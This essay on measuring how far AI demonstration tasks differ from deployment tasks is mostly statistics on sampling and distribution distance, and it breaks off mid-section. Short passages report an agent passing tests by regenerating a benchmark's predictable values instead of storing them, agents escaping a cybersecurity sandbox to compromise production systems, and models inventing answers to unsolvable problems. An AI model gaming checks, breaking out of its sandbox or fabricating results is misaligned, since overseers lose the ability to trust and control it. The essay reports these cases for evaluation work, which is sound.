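# How far an AI demonstration's tasks are from the tasks of deployment, and how to measure it

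## What a demonstration shows and what deployment demands

In an AI demonstration, a presenter shows an audience one or more runs of an AI system, under conditions the presenter controls, to persuade or inform them. Companies demonstrate products at launch events, vendors demonstrate them to buyers, and researchers demonstrate new capabilities to regulators and to each other. Deployment is the system's real use, where customers and colleagues supply the tasks and nobody arranges the conditions in advance. Most viewers watch a demonstration to judge how the system will perform in deployment. How well they can judge this depends on how closely the demonstrated tasks resemble those in deployment.

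The launch of OpenAI's Dots on 29 September 2026 is a useful case because part of it went wrong. Dots are agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks, and OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes them as "always-on agents built to handle everything". At the company's DevDay conference in San Francisco, Holly Li of the product team phoned a Dot she had named Dottie and asked it to catch her up on the previous night's user testing (Landymore, 2026, *New OpenAI Product Fails Spectacularly During Live On-Stage Demo*). The agent said it was checking, then was silent for about ten seconds. When Li asked how it was going, it replied that it was "still checking", and she joked that Dottie was having a slow morning. The demonstration involved a fictional music app, according to Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026), so the user testing was presumably fictional too.

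OpenAI does not appear to have given a cause, and neither Landymore nor The American Bazaar's *OpenAI’s new AI agent has a ‘slow morning’* (2026) reports one. A poor connection, missing test data or a task that takes longer than ten seconds would have looked the same to people in the hall. Voice chat later failed for another presenter, Romain Huet. Yáñez-Richards's *OpenAI presenta a sus agentes Dots entre fallos en vivo* also reports that one demonstration went ahead only with typed instructions. The two hitches may have had a common cause, but these accounts do not establish that.

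Whatever the cause, this was a single run on one task drawn from a set that nobody has described. A demonstration can fail with an agent that handles 95% of such requests and succeed with one that handles only 5%. A buyer would have learned about as little from a prompt answer by Dottie as from the silence. The sample looks even smaller given the range of work on offer. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* lists access to more than 4,000 apps, and uses ranging from preparing a forgotten invoice to writing bug fixes and adding laboratory data to a scientist's paper.

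### The five parts of a task

Comparing a demonstration with deployment requires defining the task in enough detail to show where the two differ. For most purposes, five parts are enough: the request, the input material, the starting state, the failures along the way and the success check.

The request is what someone asks of the system, such as a customer's message that a jug arrived cracked and she wants her money back. The input material is what the system has to work on, here the order record and the customer's photograph of the jug. The starting state is the state of the agent and its surroundings when the request arrives: the order database, the refund policy on file, the tools the agent can use, and anything it has kept from earlier work. Failures along the way are faults during the run, such as a payment service that times out. The success check is the rule for deciding whether the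 task was done correctly. Here, the correct sum must reach the correct customer exactly once, within the refund policy.

Changing any part makes it a different task, even if the wording of the request stays the same. The press accounts of the Dots launch give Li's request word for word but almost nothing about the other four parts. They also disagree about the result. Landymore writes that the agent never replied, whereas Engadget reports that it took a long time to respond. A ten-second wait is a failure on stage, but an answer after two minutes might count as a success for an agent that works overnight and reports in the morning.

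The choice of success check alone can change a score substantially. *DEMM-Bench* (2026), a paper on the evidence that agent systems produce for oversight, cites a study in which David Rein had active maintainers of software projects review 296 AI-generated pull requests, or proposed changes to code. The maintainers' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points lower than the automated score from SWE-bench, a benchmark that grades such changes by running tests. A buyer who saw only the automated score would have greatly overestimated how much of the code the maintainers would accept.

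### Two sets of tasks and the difference between them

A demonstration draws its tasks from a distribution Q. The deployment distribution, P, is how often each kind of task will occur once the system is in use. The tasks the presenter runs are the task sample. If the presenter picks one request by hand, Q may contain only that request.

Let s(t) be the probability that the system succeeds on a task of kind t. The success rate under Q is the sum of Q(t) × s(t) over all kinds of task, and the rate under P is the sum of P(t) × s(t). The quantity of interest is the rate under P minus the rate under Q:

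Δ = Σ [P(t) − Q(t)] × s(t)

Suppose the refund agent succeeds on 90% of tidy requests and 50% of messy ones. The presenter shows only tidy requests, so the rate under Q is 90%. In deployment, 40% of requests are messy, so the rate under P is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50%, or 74%. Δ is −16 percentage points.

Δ depends both on how P and Q differ and on how the agent's success rate varies across kinds of task. Even if P and Q are far apart by a measure such as total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between their shares), Δ will be zero if the agent succeeds equally often on every kind of task. An unrepresentative demonstration can also understate how well the system will do in deployment. If the presenter picks unusually hard tasks, Δ will be positive. The calculation assumes that the demonstration and deployment use the same success check. If the presenter accepts any polite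 reply and the shop accepts only a correct payment, the two rates measure different things, and their difference has no clear meaning.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) subtract in the opposite order in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, defining the gap as the score in simulation minus the score in the real environment. By that convention, the refund agent's gap is +16 points, and a larger number means a larger drop in score from simulation to the real environment.

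### Four dimensions on which the tasks differ

With the success check fixed, P and Q can differ in the four remaining parts of a task. Each part corresponds to one dimension of the distance between a demonstration and deployment.

Input source means who or what produced the material the system works on, and what was done to it beforehand. For the demonstration, an employee of the shop photographs a cracked jug on a white table. In deployment, a customer takes the photograph with a phone in a dark hallway and leaves the crack out of frame.

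State freshness is how up to date the starting state is with the world it describes. A presenter might load a new copy of the order database an hour before a demonstration, while the live database used in deployment may still list a parcel as in transit two days after the customer opened it.

A demonstration may contain no failures, with every call to the payment service working the first time, or it may contain only staged failures, whose cause the presenter already knows. Engineers call this technique failure injection. They deliberately cause a timeout, for example, or feed in wrong data to see how the system copes. A natural failure arises in real use without anyone planning it. The payment service might send a refund but lose the confirmation, so that an agent that sensibly tries again pays the customer twice.

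These cases distort Q differently. In a demonstration without faults, the share of faulty runs is zero. A staged fault may well raise that share above its level in deployment, but the faults that cost the shop money are still missing. Natural failures can happen at live events, and Dottie's silence looks like one, since no account suggests that anybody planned it. Engadget remarked during the event that Apple has moved away from live demonstrations because there is always room for failure. A company that shows a recording can leave out a failed run.

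Prompt selection is how someone chose and worded the requests in a demonstration. The presenter types one sentence with the order number and the reason for the refund. A real customer may ask where one parcel is, demand a refund for another and change her address, all in one message without an order number.

The dimensions do not vary independently. During a holiday sale, for example, the database falls behind, the payment service slows down and customers write angrier messages. A presenter could match the deployment's shares of stale records and timeouts without ever running a task that has both. Liu and colleagues make a similar point about noisy inputs that coincide with delays, and they consider joint tests of this sort part of the most important open challenge in benchmarking agents.

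### Two published ways of dividing the gap

Liu and colleagues borrow their division from robotics, where engineers have long seen machines trained in simulators do worse in the physical world. They start from the Markov decision process, a mathematical description of an agent that acts step by step, and group the differences between simulation and reality under four of its elements. The observation gap covers what the agent reads, including typing errors, other languages and badly scanned text. The action gap covers the tools it can choose from, such as two tools with the same name. The transition gap covers what happens after the agent acts, such as a timeout or an incomplete reply. The reward gap covers costs that matter in real use but are missing from the simulation, such as delay and money.

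Their main illustration comes from tests of tool calling in several languages. When the instruction changed from English to Chinese, the error rate rose from 13.5% to 28.5% for an agent running on GPT-5, and from 5.5% to 46.5% for one running on Qwen3-Next-80B. The models often interpreted the request correctly and chose the right tool, but filled in values in Chinese where the software expected English. In Igbo, a language with far less text online, the error rates were 20% and 32%, worse than in English but better than in Chinese. How unusual an input looks is evidently a poor guide to how much it will lower the success rate, which is a reason to measure s(t) for each kind of task rather than guess it.

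*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two gaps that can remain after an evaluator, such as a test suite, accepts AI-produced software for release. The requirement gap is the difference between what the people responsible want and what they wrote down. The model gap is the difference between the conditions the evaluation assumes and those of the real world. In one case, an agent asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple kind of database, achieved a sixfold gain and passed every correctness test by regenerating the benchmark's predictable values instead of storing them. Nobody had written down that a store must keep what its users put in, which is a requirement gap. The benchmark also didn't include the arbitrary values that real users store, which is a model gap.

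| Part of the task | Dimension | Liu and colleagues | Krentsel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Prompt selection | Observation, for the wording only | Model gap |
| Input material | Input source | Observation | Model gap |
| Starting state | State freshness | Action, for the available tools only | Model gap |
| Failures along the way | Absent or staged failures | Transition | Model gap |
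| Success check | None: the same on both sides | Reward | Mainly requirement gap |

The match with Liu and colleagues is loose in two places that matter for demonstrations. Their elements describe how the environment responds to an agent once a task is under way, so they don't cover the presenter's choice of tasks. Their version of the decision process also has no distribution over starting states, which is where a freshly loaded database would appear. The word "reward" also doesn't always refer to grading. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), which turns the same four elements into tests for tool-using agents, puts misleading tool descriptions under that heading. Such descriptions affect which tool the agent picks but not the grading, and under the five-part definition they belong to the starting state.

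The two-gap framework is coarser, since all four dimensions fall inside the model gap, but it shows a limit on what Δ can measure. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a manager who sees the need for human approval only after an agent has processed its first four-figure refund. Even if the refund agent's demonstration had matched deployment in every respect, with P equal to Q, the agent would still have passed a check that lacked the approval rule. They also argue that in an open, changing world nobody can generally certify either gap as closed. For the shop, this means that P is itself an estimate that will go out of date, because a new courier or payment provider will change the mix of tasks.

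### Possibility claims and rate claims

How much the gap between demonstration and deployment matters depends on what the presenter claims. A single run can show that a system is able to do a task, but it provides little evidence of how often the system will succeed. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on agents, includes this distinction among its rules for reading evidence. One completed run can be valuable evidence of feasibility while revealing little about rare, severe failures.

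A possibility claim requires one genuine success and an honest description of the conditions under which it happened, but not P. Open-world evaluations, which set an agent a long task in a real setting, are best suited to supporting such claims. Sometimes a possibility claim is the only one that matters. Krentsel and colleagues recount that in July 2026, agents working on cybersecurity benchmarks escaped their sandbox, reached the internet and compromised production infrastructure. This was enough to conclude that agents can do this and that the sandbox was inadequate, without knowing how often they do it.

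A rate claim does need P, because "usually" means "on most of the tasks that will arrive". OpenAI's story of the tester whose Dot noticed a forgotten invoice, prepared it and sent it after approval supports a possibility claim. It doesn't show how many invoices other Dots missed, or prepared for work that nobody had done. The American Bazaar reports OpenAI's warning that Dots can make mistakes and that users should review consequential work. The warning implies a success rate below 100% but doesn't specify the rate.

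Failed runs are just as limited as evidence. Dottie's silence shows that Dots don't always answer promptly, which few buyers would have doubted, but it doesn't show that a Dot cannot summarise a night of user testing. The owner of the invented shop is in a harder position than the audience at DevDay. She has to decide whether to let an agent pay out money to thousands of customers, and one successful demonstrated refund doesn't give her the number she needs. To get it, she has to know which tasks the presenter ran and which tasks her customers will send.

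## Describing the demonstration's tasks and the deployment's tasks

The presenter can describe the demonstration's tasks by filling in a short record for each run. Sampling customers' requests to the shop takes more work, because every source leaves some of them out.

### A record for every run

The record has six entries. The right-hand column shows how a presenter might complete them for one run of the invented refund agent.

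| Entry | What to write down | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Who or what produced it, and every change made before the run | Photograph taken by a shop employee, then cropped and brightened |
| Starting state | How and when someone set it up | Copy of the order database loaded one hour earlier; agent's memory empty |
| Faults | Every fault during the run, and whether the presenter caused it | None observed |
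| Request | Who wrote it and who chose it | Presenter wrote and chose it |
| Attempts | How often anyone ran this task, including rehearsals | One run reported |
| Human help | Every hint, correction or approval during the run | Presenter approved the payment |

Presenters who do not know an entry should write "unknown" rather than "none". A blank under faults could mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody looked.

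A copy of the starting state is worth saving before the agent acts, because the state is hard to reconstruct afterwards. *CoArena* (2026), which describes a system for evaluating computer-using agents, shows a useful way to do this. In its example, an agent asked to find a non-stop flight produced an itinerary with one stop. The stored entry holds a snapshot of the desktop from before the agent's first action, a content hash (a short code that changes if anyone alters the snapshot) and the rule for grading the result. The system publishes the entry only if replaying the failed run reproduces the failure and a successful run passes the same rule.

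The presenter should also note any resets between runs. Testers of agents often wipe and reload the environment before every trial, as *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends, so that one test cannot contaminate the next. This makes the runs comparable, but every run may then start from a state that the live system will have only on its first day.

*AI Agent Systems* (2026) calls for disclosure of retries and human intervention in tests of software agents. The audience of a demonstration needs the same disclosure, because one success in ten attempts looks the same as one success in one attempt when only the success is shown.

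The result belongs next to the six entries. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends reporting separately whether the agent attempted the task, technically completed it, complied with policy and achieved an externally verifiable outcome. For example, an agent that refunds a customer for a jug returned after the deadline completes the task but breaks the policy. A bank statement would verify the payment better than the agent's own message, which isn't external evidence.

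### Where a deployment sample comes from

If the agent or an earlier version of it is already in use, the obvious source of deployment tasks is a random sample of its logs. For example, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often a new model would misbehave. They sampled user messages so that every eligible message had the same chance of selection.

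In defining "eligible", the researchers left out users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving models, as well as temporary chats, employees, enterprise customers and traffic from other companies' software. They also dropped conversations with file attachments for technical reasons. At the refund shop, the attachment rule would remove every conversation in which a customer sent a photograph of the damage.

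The choice of period also matters, because a long period covers seasonal changes, while a recent one is likely to be closer to what the agent will face next. Williams and colleagues used long periods and later suspected that recent data would have served them better, because rates of misbehaviour often varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models. Changes to the models' standing instructions may explain part of the variation during deployment.

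A shop that has never used an agent can draw on past tickets from the process it wants to replace, which is a common starting point. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 teams that had agents in use or on trial. Five of the teams had built their own test sets, and four of those drew on existing material such as logs, support tickets and test cases. Tickets leave out customers who gave up before reaching anyone. They may also contain a staff member's tidy summary instead of the customer's message, in which case the owner should look for the original.

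The agent can also run alongside the current process in what engineers call shadow mode. It receives real inputs, but the software blocks its actions, as *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes. Staff answer the customer as before, and the owner compares their decision with the agent's. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide for smaller companies, recommends the practice because it reveals missing data, fragile connections between systems and employees' unrecorded corrections. However, customers never see the agent's replies, so the sample doesn't include their reactions. The agent also sends no payments, so the sample can't include a lost confirmation that leads to a double refund.

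A pilot supplies those reactions, but usually on easier tasks. *MetaRoute-Bench* (2026) proposes moving from historical records to shadow mode, then to low-risk live tasks with strict cost limits and a human to fall back on, and finally to a randomised comparison. A sample from the low-risk stage will contain few of the requests most likely to cause losses. Customers who volunteer for the pilot may also be more patient than the rest.

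Public usage data are the easiest to obtain, but their tasks are the least like those of any particular business. The best-known collection, WildChat, comes from people who received free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for agreeing to have their conversations published. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared it with conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that WildChat over-represents expert users and contains many automated requests built from identical templates. By about September 2024, simple factual lookups made up 49.2% of tasks on Copilot and 16.6% in WildChat.

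WildChat's public release also omits conversations flagged as toxic, according to *Worth the Wait?* (2026). Company reports on usage have gaps too. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points out that two companies' recent reports never mention erotic content. Despite WildChat's omissions, Williams and colleagues found that forecasts based on it were informative, though weaker than those based on OpenAI's own logs. Such data might show how people word a request to a chatbot, but they cannot show how often the shop's customers dispute a charge.

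### Before any users exist

An entirely new service has no logs or tickets, so its owner has to learn about the work from people who know it. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a method in *AlphaEval*. They gathered 94 tasks from seven companies, spending about a month with each company in online meetings and on-site visits.

Each company began by demonstrating its whole workflow, and the task often turned out to be much more complex than the company had described. One partner that handled clinical trial data asked for a tool to convert Word documents to JSON, a format for structured data. The meetings showed that the agent would have to identify the phases of a trial, extract the rules that trigger each step, match them to fields on a form and check the constraints. The researchers and the company then agreed on a part of the process that could stand alone as a test. Where they could,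 they took the correct answers from real decisions. In one task, the agent had to pick six of 24 applicants for an internship, and its score depended on whom the organisation had chosen to interview.

Lu and colleagues ran 14 combinations of six models and four agent products on these tasks. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code, averaged 64.41 points out of 100. Scores include partial credit, so this does not mean that the agent completed 64% of the tasks. The same model scored only 53.45 in OpenAI's Codex, so a demonstration of a model in one product is weak evidence of how it will do in another. Average scores by field ranged from 62.0 in technology research to 30.0 in human resources, where no combination exceeded 38.91. When a procurement problem had no solution, most responses gave an invented one. The models date from early 2026, and newer ones would probably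 do better.

AlphaEval's method identifies the kinds of task but not how often each occurs. The benchmark has 23 procurement tasks and 11 human resources tasks because that is what the partners contributed, and the proportions in any one company will differ. An owner who copied the method would still have to ask experienced staff to estimate what share of tasks each kind makes up, and record the estimates as ranges, such as 10% to 30% unclear requests, until real requests arrived.

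Another option is to have a language model play the customers. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Hannah Li, 2026) cites several studies in which simulated users behaved quite differently from people, depending on the task. Simulated customers may suggest kinds of request that nobody had thought of, but how often they make each kind is not evidence of P.

### The refund example in numbers

The invented shop does have records, so the owner draws 400 refund requests at random from its message log and sorts them into four kinds. A simple refund concerns one item and comes with an order number and a reason. A changed order is one the customer altered after paying, so the sum owed differs from the sum on the original receipt. A disputed charge is one the customer has already contested with her bank, so a careless refund would pay her twice. An unclear request leaves out which order it concerns or what the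 customer wants.

The presenter's demonstration consists of 20 runs, of which 19 succeed.

| Kind of request | Demonstration runs | Share of demonstration (Q) | Logged requests | Share of log sample (P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple refund | 14 | 70% | 160 | 40% |
| Changed order | 4 | 20% | 100 | 25% |
| Disputed charge | 2 | 10% | 60 | 15% |
| Unclear request | 0 | 0% | 80 | 20% |
| Total | 20 | 100% | 400 | 100% |

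The presenter can truthfully report a 95% success rate, but the sample contained no unclear requests, which make up a fifth of the shop's log. The share of each kind of request in the log estimates P only if the agent will receive everything that now reaches the staff, and it may not.

### Agents often get a smaller job

Pan and colleagues found that companies heavily restrict the agents they deploy. Besides conducting 20 interviews, they surveyed 306 practitioners between July and October 2025 and analysed the 86 responses about systems in production or on trial. About 68% of these systems ran for at most ten steps before a human intervened, and 47% for fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 interview cases, the agent followed a workflow predefined by its developers. For over half of the surveyed systems, the main users were the company's own employees, who can catch errors before they reach a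 customer. Some teams let their agents only read data. One such agent investigates faults in a company's systems and writes reports, which engineers use to decide what to do.

This job is much narrower than handling "everything", which is how OpenAI described the purpose of its Dots. The study is limited because its interviews began with the researchers' professional contacts, most of the teams were in the Americas, and agents have improved considerably since 2025. The researchers warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Still, the teams imposed these restrictions because they could not otherwise make the agents reliable enough, and a shop about to let software pay out money has the same concern.

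Restricting which requests the agent handles changes P. Suppose the owner keeps disputed charges for her staff. The agent then handles only the other 340 requests in the sample, of which 47% are simple refunds, 29% changed orders and 24% unclear. If the disputed charges were the hardest kind, the agent will do better in deployment than we would predict from the full log. The restriction also requires someone or something to recognise a disputed charge before the agent acts on it.

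The success check may also change. If the agent only drafts refunds for an employee to approve, the demonstration should be judged on the drafts. A demonstration of unsupervised payments would test an ability the shop doesn't plan to use.

### Counting requests, customers or costs

The shares in the table give each request equal weight, so customers who send more requests count for more. This suits an owner who wants to know how many requests the agent will get wrong. To estimate how many customers will have a bad experience, she should weight by customer instead. Suppose that five resellers sent all 100 changed orders and 300 other customers sent one request each. Changed orders would then be 25% of requests but come from under 2% of customers.

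Frequent users can use an AI system differently from occasional users. Hicke and Tomlinson followed about 12,000 Copilot users over six months in 2024 and found that the most active ones wrote more complex messages, brought more professional tasks and completed more of them. These differences were about ten times as large as the changes in any individual's behaviour over the period. A log sample weighted by request would therefore overstate the typical Copilot user's skill.

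Weighting requests by the cost of an error changes their shares again. If a mistake on a disputed charge costs ten times as much as any other mistake, disputed charges carry 64% of the weight although they are 15% of requests (15 × 10 = 150, out of 150 + 85). In AlphaEval, weighting by value changed the ranking of the agents. Codex with Opus 4.6 had a higher average score than Claude Code with Gemini 3 Pro, 53.45 against 50.78. But AlphaEval also estimates what it would cost to have people do each field's tasks. By that measure Codex delivered less, about $86,000 to $129,000 of work against $89,000 to $133,000, because Claude Code did better in fields with expensive labour. An owner can calculate all three versions from the same 400 requests if she records the customer and the sum at stake for each.

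### Requests change after launch

P will change after it is sampled. On Copilot, lookups fell from 62.4% of tasks to 49.2% in six months, while more demanding work such as writing text and gathering information grew. Hicke and Tomlinson attribute most of this to newcomers who used the system differently from earlier adopters. Individual users changed little, and the population changed about three times as much.

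*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) found that WildChat users kept trying new types of request with every session, although their wording settled after the first few sessions. This may be compatible with Hicke and Tomlinson's result, because they sorted conversations into only nine broad purposes, and a person can ask for many new things within each one.

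In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) compared earlier and later WildChat requests using a similarity score on which 1 means identical. Random samples from the whole collection scored 0.96 against each other, while samples from different periods averaged 0.54. In the small set of requests they read themselves, later ones tended to be longer and more specific.

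Users also adjust their requests in response to the system, and Li uses invented figures to show how this can make average scores misleading. Two models draft emails, and both produce a usable draft for 90% of routine requests. The better model's drafts are excellent 80% of the time and the weaker model's 10%. Users who receive an excellent draft then ask for something difficult, where the better model succeeds 70% of the time and the weaker one 30%. In the second round, the better model therefore gets 80 difficult requests and 10 routine ones, while the weaker model gets 10 difficult and 80 routine. Averaged over both rounds, the better model scores 81.1% and the weaker one 86.65%, although the better model is at least as good on every kind of request.

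A good refund agent's average success rate could also fall, without the agent getting worse, if customers who had taken complicated requests to the telephone line began to bring them to the agent. Conversely, an agent that steers customers towards easy requests will raise its average without getting better at anything. The owner can distinguish a change in the mix of requests from a change in the agent's ability only if she tracks the share and success rate of each kind of request separately.

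Li's argument also implies that an older system's logs will contain almost no requests for tasks the system does badly, because people stop asking for them. A sample drawn from those logs will therefore contain few of the tasks on which a new agent could improve most.

### Kinds of request that the sample missed

Even a random sample will miss some rare kinds of request. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next request will be of a kind absent from the sample. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the sample size. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces the method to Alan Turing and Irving J. Good's work at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) uses it to estimate the chance that the next randomly generated input will make a program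 do something new.

The four kinds in the refund table are too broad for this estimate because none of them occurs exactly once. Suppose the owner sorts the 400 requests into narrower kinds, such as a gift bought with a voucher or a parcel that customs opened. If 12 kinds appear exactly once, the estimate is 12/400, or 3%. With 1,000 requests a month, about 30 would be of kinds she has never examined.

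This works because each request in the sample can stand in for a new one, with the other 399 as the earlier requests. Its kind is absent from the other 399 exactly when that kind occurred only once in the sample, which is true of 12 of the 400 requests. If p is the probability of a kind and n is the sample size, the expected value of the estimate is the sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ over all kinds, which is also the chance that a new request will be of a kind absent from n − 1 earlier ones.

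The result depends on how finely the owner divides requests into kinds. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) points out that counting paraphrases as separate kinds inflates the estimate, and merging kinds that the agent handles differently would hide real gaps. A sensible rule is to separate two requests only if the agent might succeed on one and fail on the other.

*Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) emphasises that small samples make the estimate unstable. In its worked example, 15 answers from a language model fell into six groups, three of which had one member, so the estimate was 3/15, or 20%. This happened to be close to the true figure of 21%, but one more single-member group would have raised it to 27%. The estimate is steadier with 400 requests, although a count of 12 single-member groups could easily have been 9 or 15 by chance.

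One example of a kind of task is also too few to measure how well the agent handles that kind. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) extend the idea in *Blind-Spot Mass* to kinds with fewer than a chosen number of examples. They sorted 275 hospital admissions by diagnosis code, and about 95% of the probability lay in categories with fewer than five cases. The shop's log could look similar if the owner divides it finely enough.

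All of this requires independent random draws from the deployment distribution, so the calculation doesn't work on a hand-picked sample. In the refund demonstration, three kinds of request appear 14, 4 and 2 times. None appears exactly once, so the formula gives 0/20, an estimate that the demonstration missed nothing, although a fifth of the shop's requests are unclear. If the presenter had chosen 20 different kinds to show off the agent's range, the formula would have given 20/20, or 100%. Both figures result from the presenter's choices and don't help predict what customers will send.

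## Measuring the distance between two task samples

The shop owner has the share of each kind of task in the presenter's 20 runs and in the 400 logged requests. A single number for the difference would let her compare this demonstration with others and, under one assumption, calculate the most the success rate could fall. The choice of measure depends on her data. Total variation distance requires her to sort the requests into kinds. A classifier two-sample test needs only examples from each sample, and maximum mean discrepancy compares numerical representations of the examples' text.

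### Total variation distance on counted categories

In symbols, the total variation distance between the two sets of shares is

TV = ½ Σ |P(t) − Q(t)|

In the refund example, the shares differ by 0.30 for simple refunds, 0.05 for changed orders, 0.05 for disputed charges and 0.20 for unclear requests. The distance is half the sum of these differences, or 0.30. Halving corrects for double counting, since every surplus in one kind of request is a shortfall in another. To match the log, the presenter would have to replace 30% of the runs, or six of the 20, by swapping six simple refunds for one changed order, one disputed charge and four unclear requests.

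Whoever sorts the two samples has to apply the same rules to both, and preferably cannot see which sample a request came from. In *RealClawBench*, Lv, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted 76,155 work sessions with the software agent OpenClaw into the same set of categories as the tasks of several public benchmarks, then compared the shares in each category. Two benchmarks scored 1.000, the maximum distance, because they had no category in common with the sessions. The researchers note that the categories were designed for OpenClaw and that the score does not mean the benchmarks' tasks are unrealistic.

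The measure works best with a modest number of kinds of task and many examples of each. It also suits an owner who wants to know how much a difference between the samples could change the success rate, because it leads directly to a limit on that change.

### How much distance chance produces

Even if the presenter had drawn the 20 requests at random from the shop's traffic, their shares would not have matched the log exactly. If a kind of request has share p, the difference between its shares in two random samples of sizes m and n has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)(1/m + 1/n)). The average absolute difference is about 0.8 times that. For samples of 20 and 400 with the log's shares, the four average differences are about 0.09, 0.08, 0.07 and 0.07, and half their sum is about 0.15.

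A measured distance of 0.30 is therefore twice the 0.15 that chance alone would produce on average. The owner should report both figures rather than subtract 0.15 from 0.30, because subtracting would usually overcorrect if the two sources really differ. Every sampling error adds to the measured distance between identical sources, since the formula ignores signs, but some errors reduce the measured distance between sources that differ.

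A permutation test shows how surprising 0.30 would be:

1. Pool all 420 requests and remove the labels that say which sample each came from.
2. Shuffle them, call the first 20 "demonstration" and the other 400 "log", and compute the distance.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times, say, and count how often the distance is at least 0.30.

With these counts, about 3% of shuffles would reach 0.30, so a random draw is an unlikely explanation. The test works because, if both samples come from the same source, the real labelling is one of many equally likely ones. *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) notes that this lets the tester set the false-alarm rate exactly.

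Another way to find the chance level is to compare real data with real data. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) reports scores for real users alongside those for simulated ones. The real users' requests scored 0.039 on coding tasks and 0.029 on writing tasks on Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related measure that is also 0 for identical distributions. A simulator with a similar score would be about as close to real users as the method can detect.

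The shuffling must keep related requests together. If the 20 runs were five requests run four times each, the sample contains only five independent choices, and the chance level is much higher than 0.15. For the same reason, *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (2026) recommends resampling complete sessions rather than individual steps when estimating uncertainty. The owner could likewise keep all of one customer's requests together.

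If the presenter always runs the same 20 scripted tasks, their shares are known exactly and only the log has sampling error, which contributes about 0.03. The 0.15 is the right comparison for testing whether the presenter could have drawn the tasks at random. Running the script more often doesn't bring its tasks closer to those of deployment. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) makes the same point about benchmarks, where more attempts at each task cannot correct an unrepresentative mix.

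### From a distance to a limit on the success rate

Δ, the change in the success rate from demonstration to deployment, is Σ [P(t) − Q(t)] × s(t), with s(t) the success rate on kind t. Some kinds are more common in deployment, and their extra shares add up to exactly the total variation distance. The other kinds lose the same total. The worst case is an agent that always succeeds on the kinds that lose share and always fails on the kinds that gain it. The rate then falls by the whole distance, and no other values of s(t) can make it fall further. The opposite case gives the largest possible rise, so

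|Δ| ≤ TV

provided that s(t) is the same in the demonstration and in deployment. The refund agent's 95% could thus fall to 65%.

This limit is loose because it ignores what the demonstration showed about each kind of task. In its worst case, the agent fails on every changed order and every disputed charge, but these made up 30% of the demonstration, so such an agent could not have scored 95%. If we take the 95% as exact, the lowest possible success rate in deployment is 72.5%, which occurs if the agent fails on every unclear request and half of the disputed charges and succeeds on everything else. The highest is about 97%, which occurs if the agent handles every unclear request and fails only on simple refunds. Reweighting, which recomputes the success rate with the deployment's shares, narrows this range further by using the result for each kind.

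A rate of 97% would be better than the demonstration's. Total variation distance has no sign, and swapping P and Q leaves it unchanged, so the owner cannot tell from 0.30 whether deployment will be harder or easier. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports a case where it was easier. Tasks built from real-world records were easier than tasks adapted from existing benchmarks and datasets, by 10.4 points on average. But the 24 entries ranked almost identically on the two sets, with a correlation of 0.99. An unrepresentative sample can be good enough for choosing between agents even when it gives the wrong success rate for each.

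A larger distance doesn't necessarily hurt performance more, either. Seegmiller and Preum trained models on one set of WildChat requests, tested them on another, and compared them with models whose training data matched the test. Requests from different user groups were slightly more alike than requests from different periods, with similarity scores of 0.61 and 0.54. But the mismatched models lost about 87% of head-to-head comparisons across user groups and 44% across periods, the opposite of the order the similarity scores alone would suggest. Part of this difference may come from the design, because both models in the comparison over time could train on the same early months.

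When the distance approaches 1, the limit becomes useless. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes the extreme case for safety tests. A model that causes harm only on requests that are almost absent from the test and almost universal in deployment can pass the test without a single harmful answer and then cause harm nearly every time. A clean result therefore gives no upper limit on harm in deployment unless the tester also assumes something about how the two sets of requests are related.

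### Different tasks or harder tasks

The limit assumes that the agent succeeds equally often on a given kind of task in both settings. When it doesn't, the change in the success rate has two parts:

Change = Σ [P(t) − Q(t)] × s_demo(t) + Σ P(t) × [s_live(t) − s_demo(t)]

The left-hand sum is the effect of a different mix of tasks, and the right-hand sum is the effect of the same kinds of task becoming harder or easier. Suppose the agent completes every simple refund in the demonstration but only 90% of them in the shop, where the payment service is slower. Simple refunds are 40% of requests, so the overall rate falls by 0.40 × 10, or 4 percentage points. This fall does not affect total variation distance, which would be zero if the presenter had matched the log's shares perfectly.

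The owner can move such an effect from the right-hand sum to the left by splitting a kind of task in two. If she counts "simple refund with a slow payment service" separately, the presenter's sample contains none and the distance goes up. She can do this only for conditions that the presenter recorded for each run.

### A classifier that tells the samples apart

Sorting requests into kinds requires someone to decide beforehand which differences count. A classifier two-sample test leaves that to a machine-learning model, which tries to tell which sample each example came from. The idea dates from 2003, and Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set it out in five steps:

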